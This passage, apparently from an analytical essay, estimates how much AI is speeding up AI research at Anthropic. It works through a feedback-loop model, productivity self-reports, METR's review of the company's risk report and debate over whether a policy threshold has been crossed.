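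Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, and a fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

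A gain of 9% corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.56. A loop of that strength cannot sustain an acceleration, but it can still increase the pace a great deal. An improvement of 10% in algorithms makes models better at research, which brings in about another 5.6%, then 3.2%, and so on. If staff and computing power keep growing at their old rates, the equations imply that the pace eventually settles at

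pace with the loop = pace without it / (1 − loop strength)

| Loop strength | Eventual pace, compared with no loop |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps rising |

In this model, AI could permanently double the pace of progress without takeoff. Even at a loop strength of 0.8, the pace would rise fivefold and then level off. A doubling that satisfies Anthropic's threshold would therefore show that AI matters to research, but not that the acceleration has become self-sustaining. From there, the pace would eventually settle at a new level if the loop strength is below 1 and keep rising if it is above 1.

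The estimate of 0.56 depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. It uses a threefold improvement a year, but Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate of tenfold, which counts the whole process of making a model. Using the tenfold figure would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the required gain per point from 15% to 7%. That is below their estimate of 9%, so by the same calculation the loop would already be self-sustaining.

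However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort yields less progress and the loop is weaker. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on this, so the size of the correction is unknown.

Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If so, an average over the past two years could understate how strong the loop is today.

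Naam is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. He calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If he means the same quantity, its present strength is 0.1 to 0.2, which would raise the pace by at most a quarter. He accepts that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, calls himself agnostic because Naam's case has to rest on many assumptions.

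### What sped up Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Indian Express describes staff polls in which users of the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

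These figures are all self-reported and measure different things. Writing eight times as much code does not mean producing eight times as many useful results. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's gain need not speed up the whole company.

Even the 12-fold figure would not meet the 15% condition. Claude Opus 5 scored 6.6 points above Opus 4.8 on Anthropic's index. If the best internal model is at least as good as Opus 5, the 12-fold gain built up over at least 22 points, or at most 12% per point.

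Marcus argues in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that Anthropic's essay shows only faster coding under human control. He thinks machines that can do anything a person can do will need new ideas, which code optimisation won't supply. That is a fair objection to treating lines of code as evidence of takeoff, but it does not explain why Anthropic's benchmark scores also started rising faster.

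METR examined that question with access to internal data. It put the plausible range for the doubled pace at 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called that estimate very uncertain.

Part of the argument consists of ruling out other causes. METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computing power, which fits the estimate above that training runs would have to grow 45-fold a year. Rodriguez relays that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025. This is consistent with Anthropic's account that human research produced the Mythos Preview jump, if AI's share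 of the acceleration grew afterwards.

The argument by elimination depends on considering every plausible alternative, and outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. In a reply that Chan and Huamani reproduce, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic defends the redactions, arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but finds it hard to say exactly how much. His agreement carries some weight because the finding puts Anthropic close to a threshold that requires it to do more about safety. However, Anthropic is preparing to sell shares and may also benefit from a reputation for rapid progress.

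If METR's figures are right, they are hard to reconcile with Naam's weak loop. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI has then raised the pace by a factor of 2/1.2, or about 1.7. This implies a loop strength of 0.4 if the effect has fully arrived, and more if it is still building.

The same calculation makes it harder to say whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold in its own policy. The pace has doubled compared with the old trend, but the policy compares it with the pace expected without AI, and that ratio is only 1.7. If the pace had tripled, which is the top of METR's range, that ratio would be 2.1 and Anthropic would be over the threshold by either measure.

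Anthropic had found no sustained doubling due to AI in its system cards, and it wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought the true value was more likely lower than higher, but found it plausible that the factor exceeded 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

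METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, in a post that thezvi quotes, goes further and reads METR's November findings as showing that Anthropic has crossed it. The estimate is 1.97, with a range from 1.3 to 3, so measurement can't settle whether the company is above or below 2. The answer depends on how much doubt the policy should allow, and a test that requires only a plausible cause seems to favour caution.

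Estimates of the speed-up rose quickly during the autumn. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 or more, its card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7, and METR put it at 1.9. Since METR's figure includes unreleased models, the rise reflects better data as well as any real change in pace.

If AI-driven research caused the acceleration, other companies with strong models should speed up too, perhaps after a delay. OpenAI's best public score rose only slightly faster from September 2025 to August 2026 than in the year before, even though its use of AI for internal coding was growing enormously. This suggests that the benefit takes time to reach released models, or that Anthropic found something OpenAI lacked. OpenAI's autumn models are the first real test of whether there is a delay, but Epoch AI's change of method makes them hard to compare with earlier ones.

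Data from inside AI companies would help more than another fit to the same scores. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI systems, and what share of technical advances AI produces. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published some data of this kind in November, showing how the perplexity of its pretraining had improved over time, and proposed perplexity as a way to track the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it can show progress in the first stage of training without relying on benchmarks. It would not capture gains from later training, where reasoning models made much of their progress.
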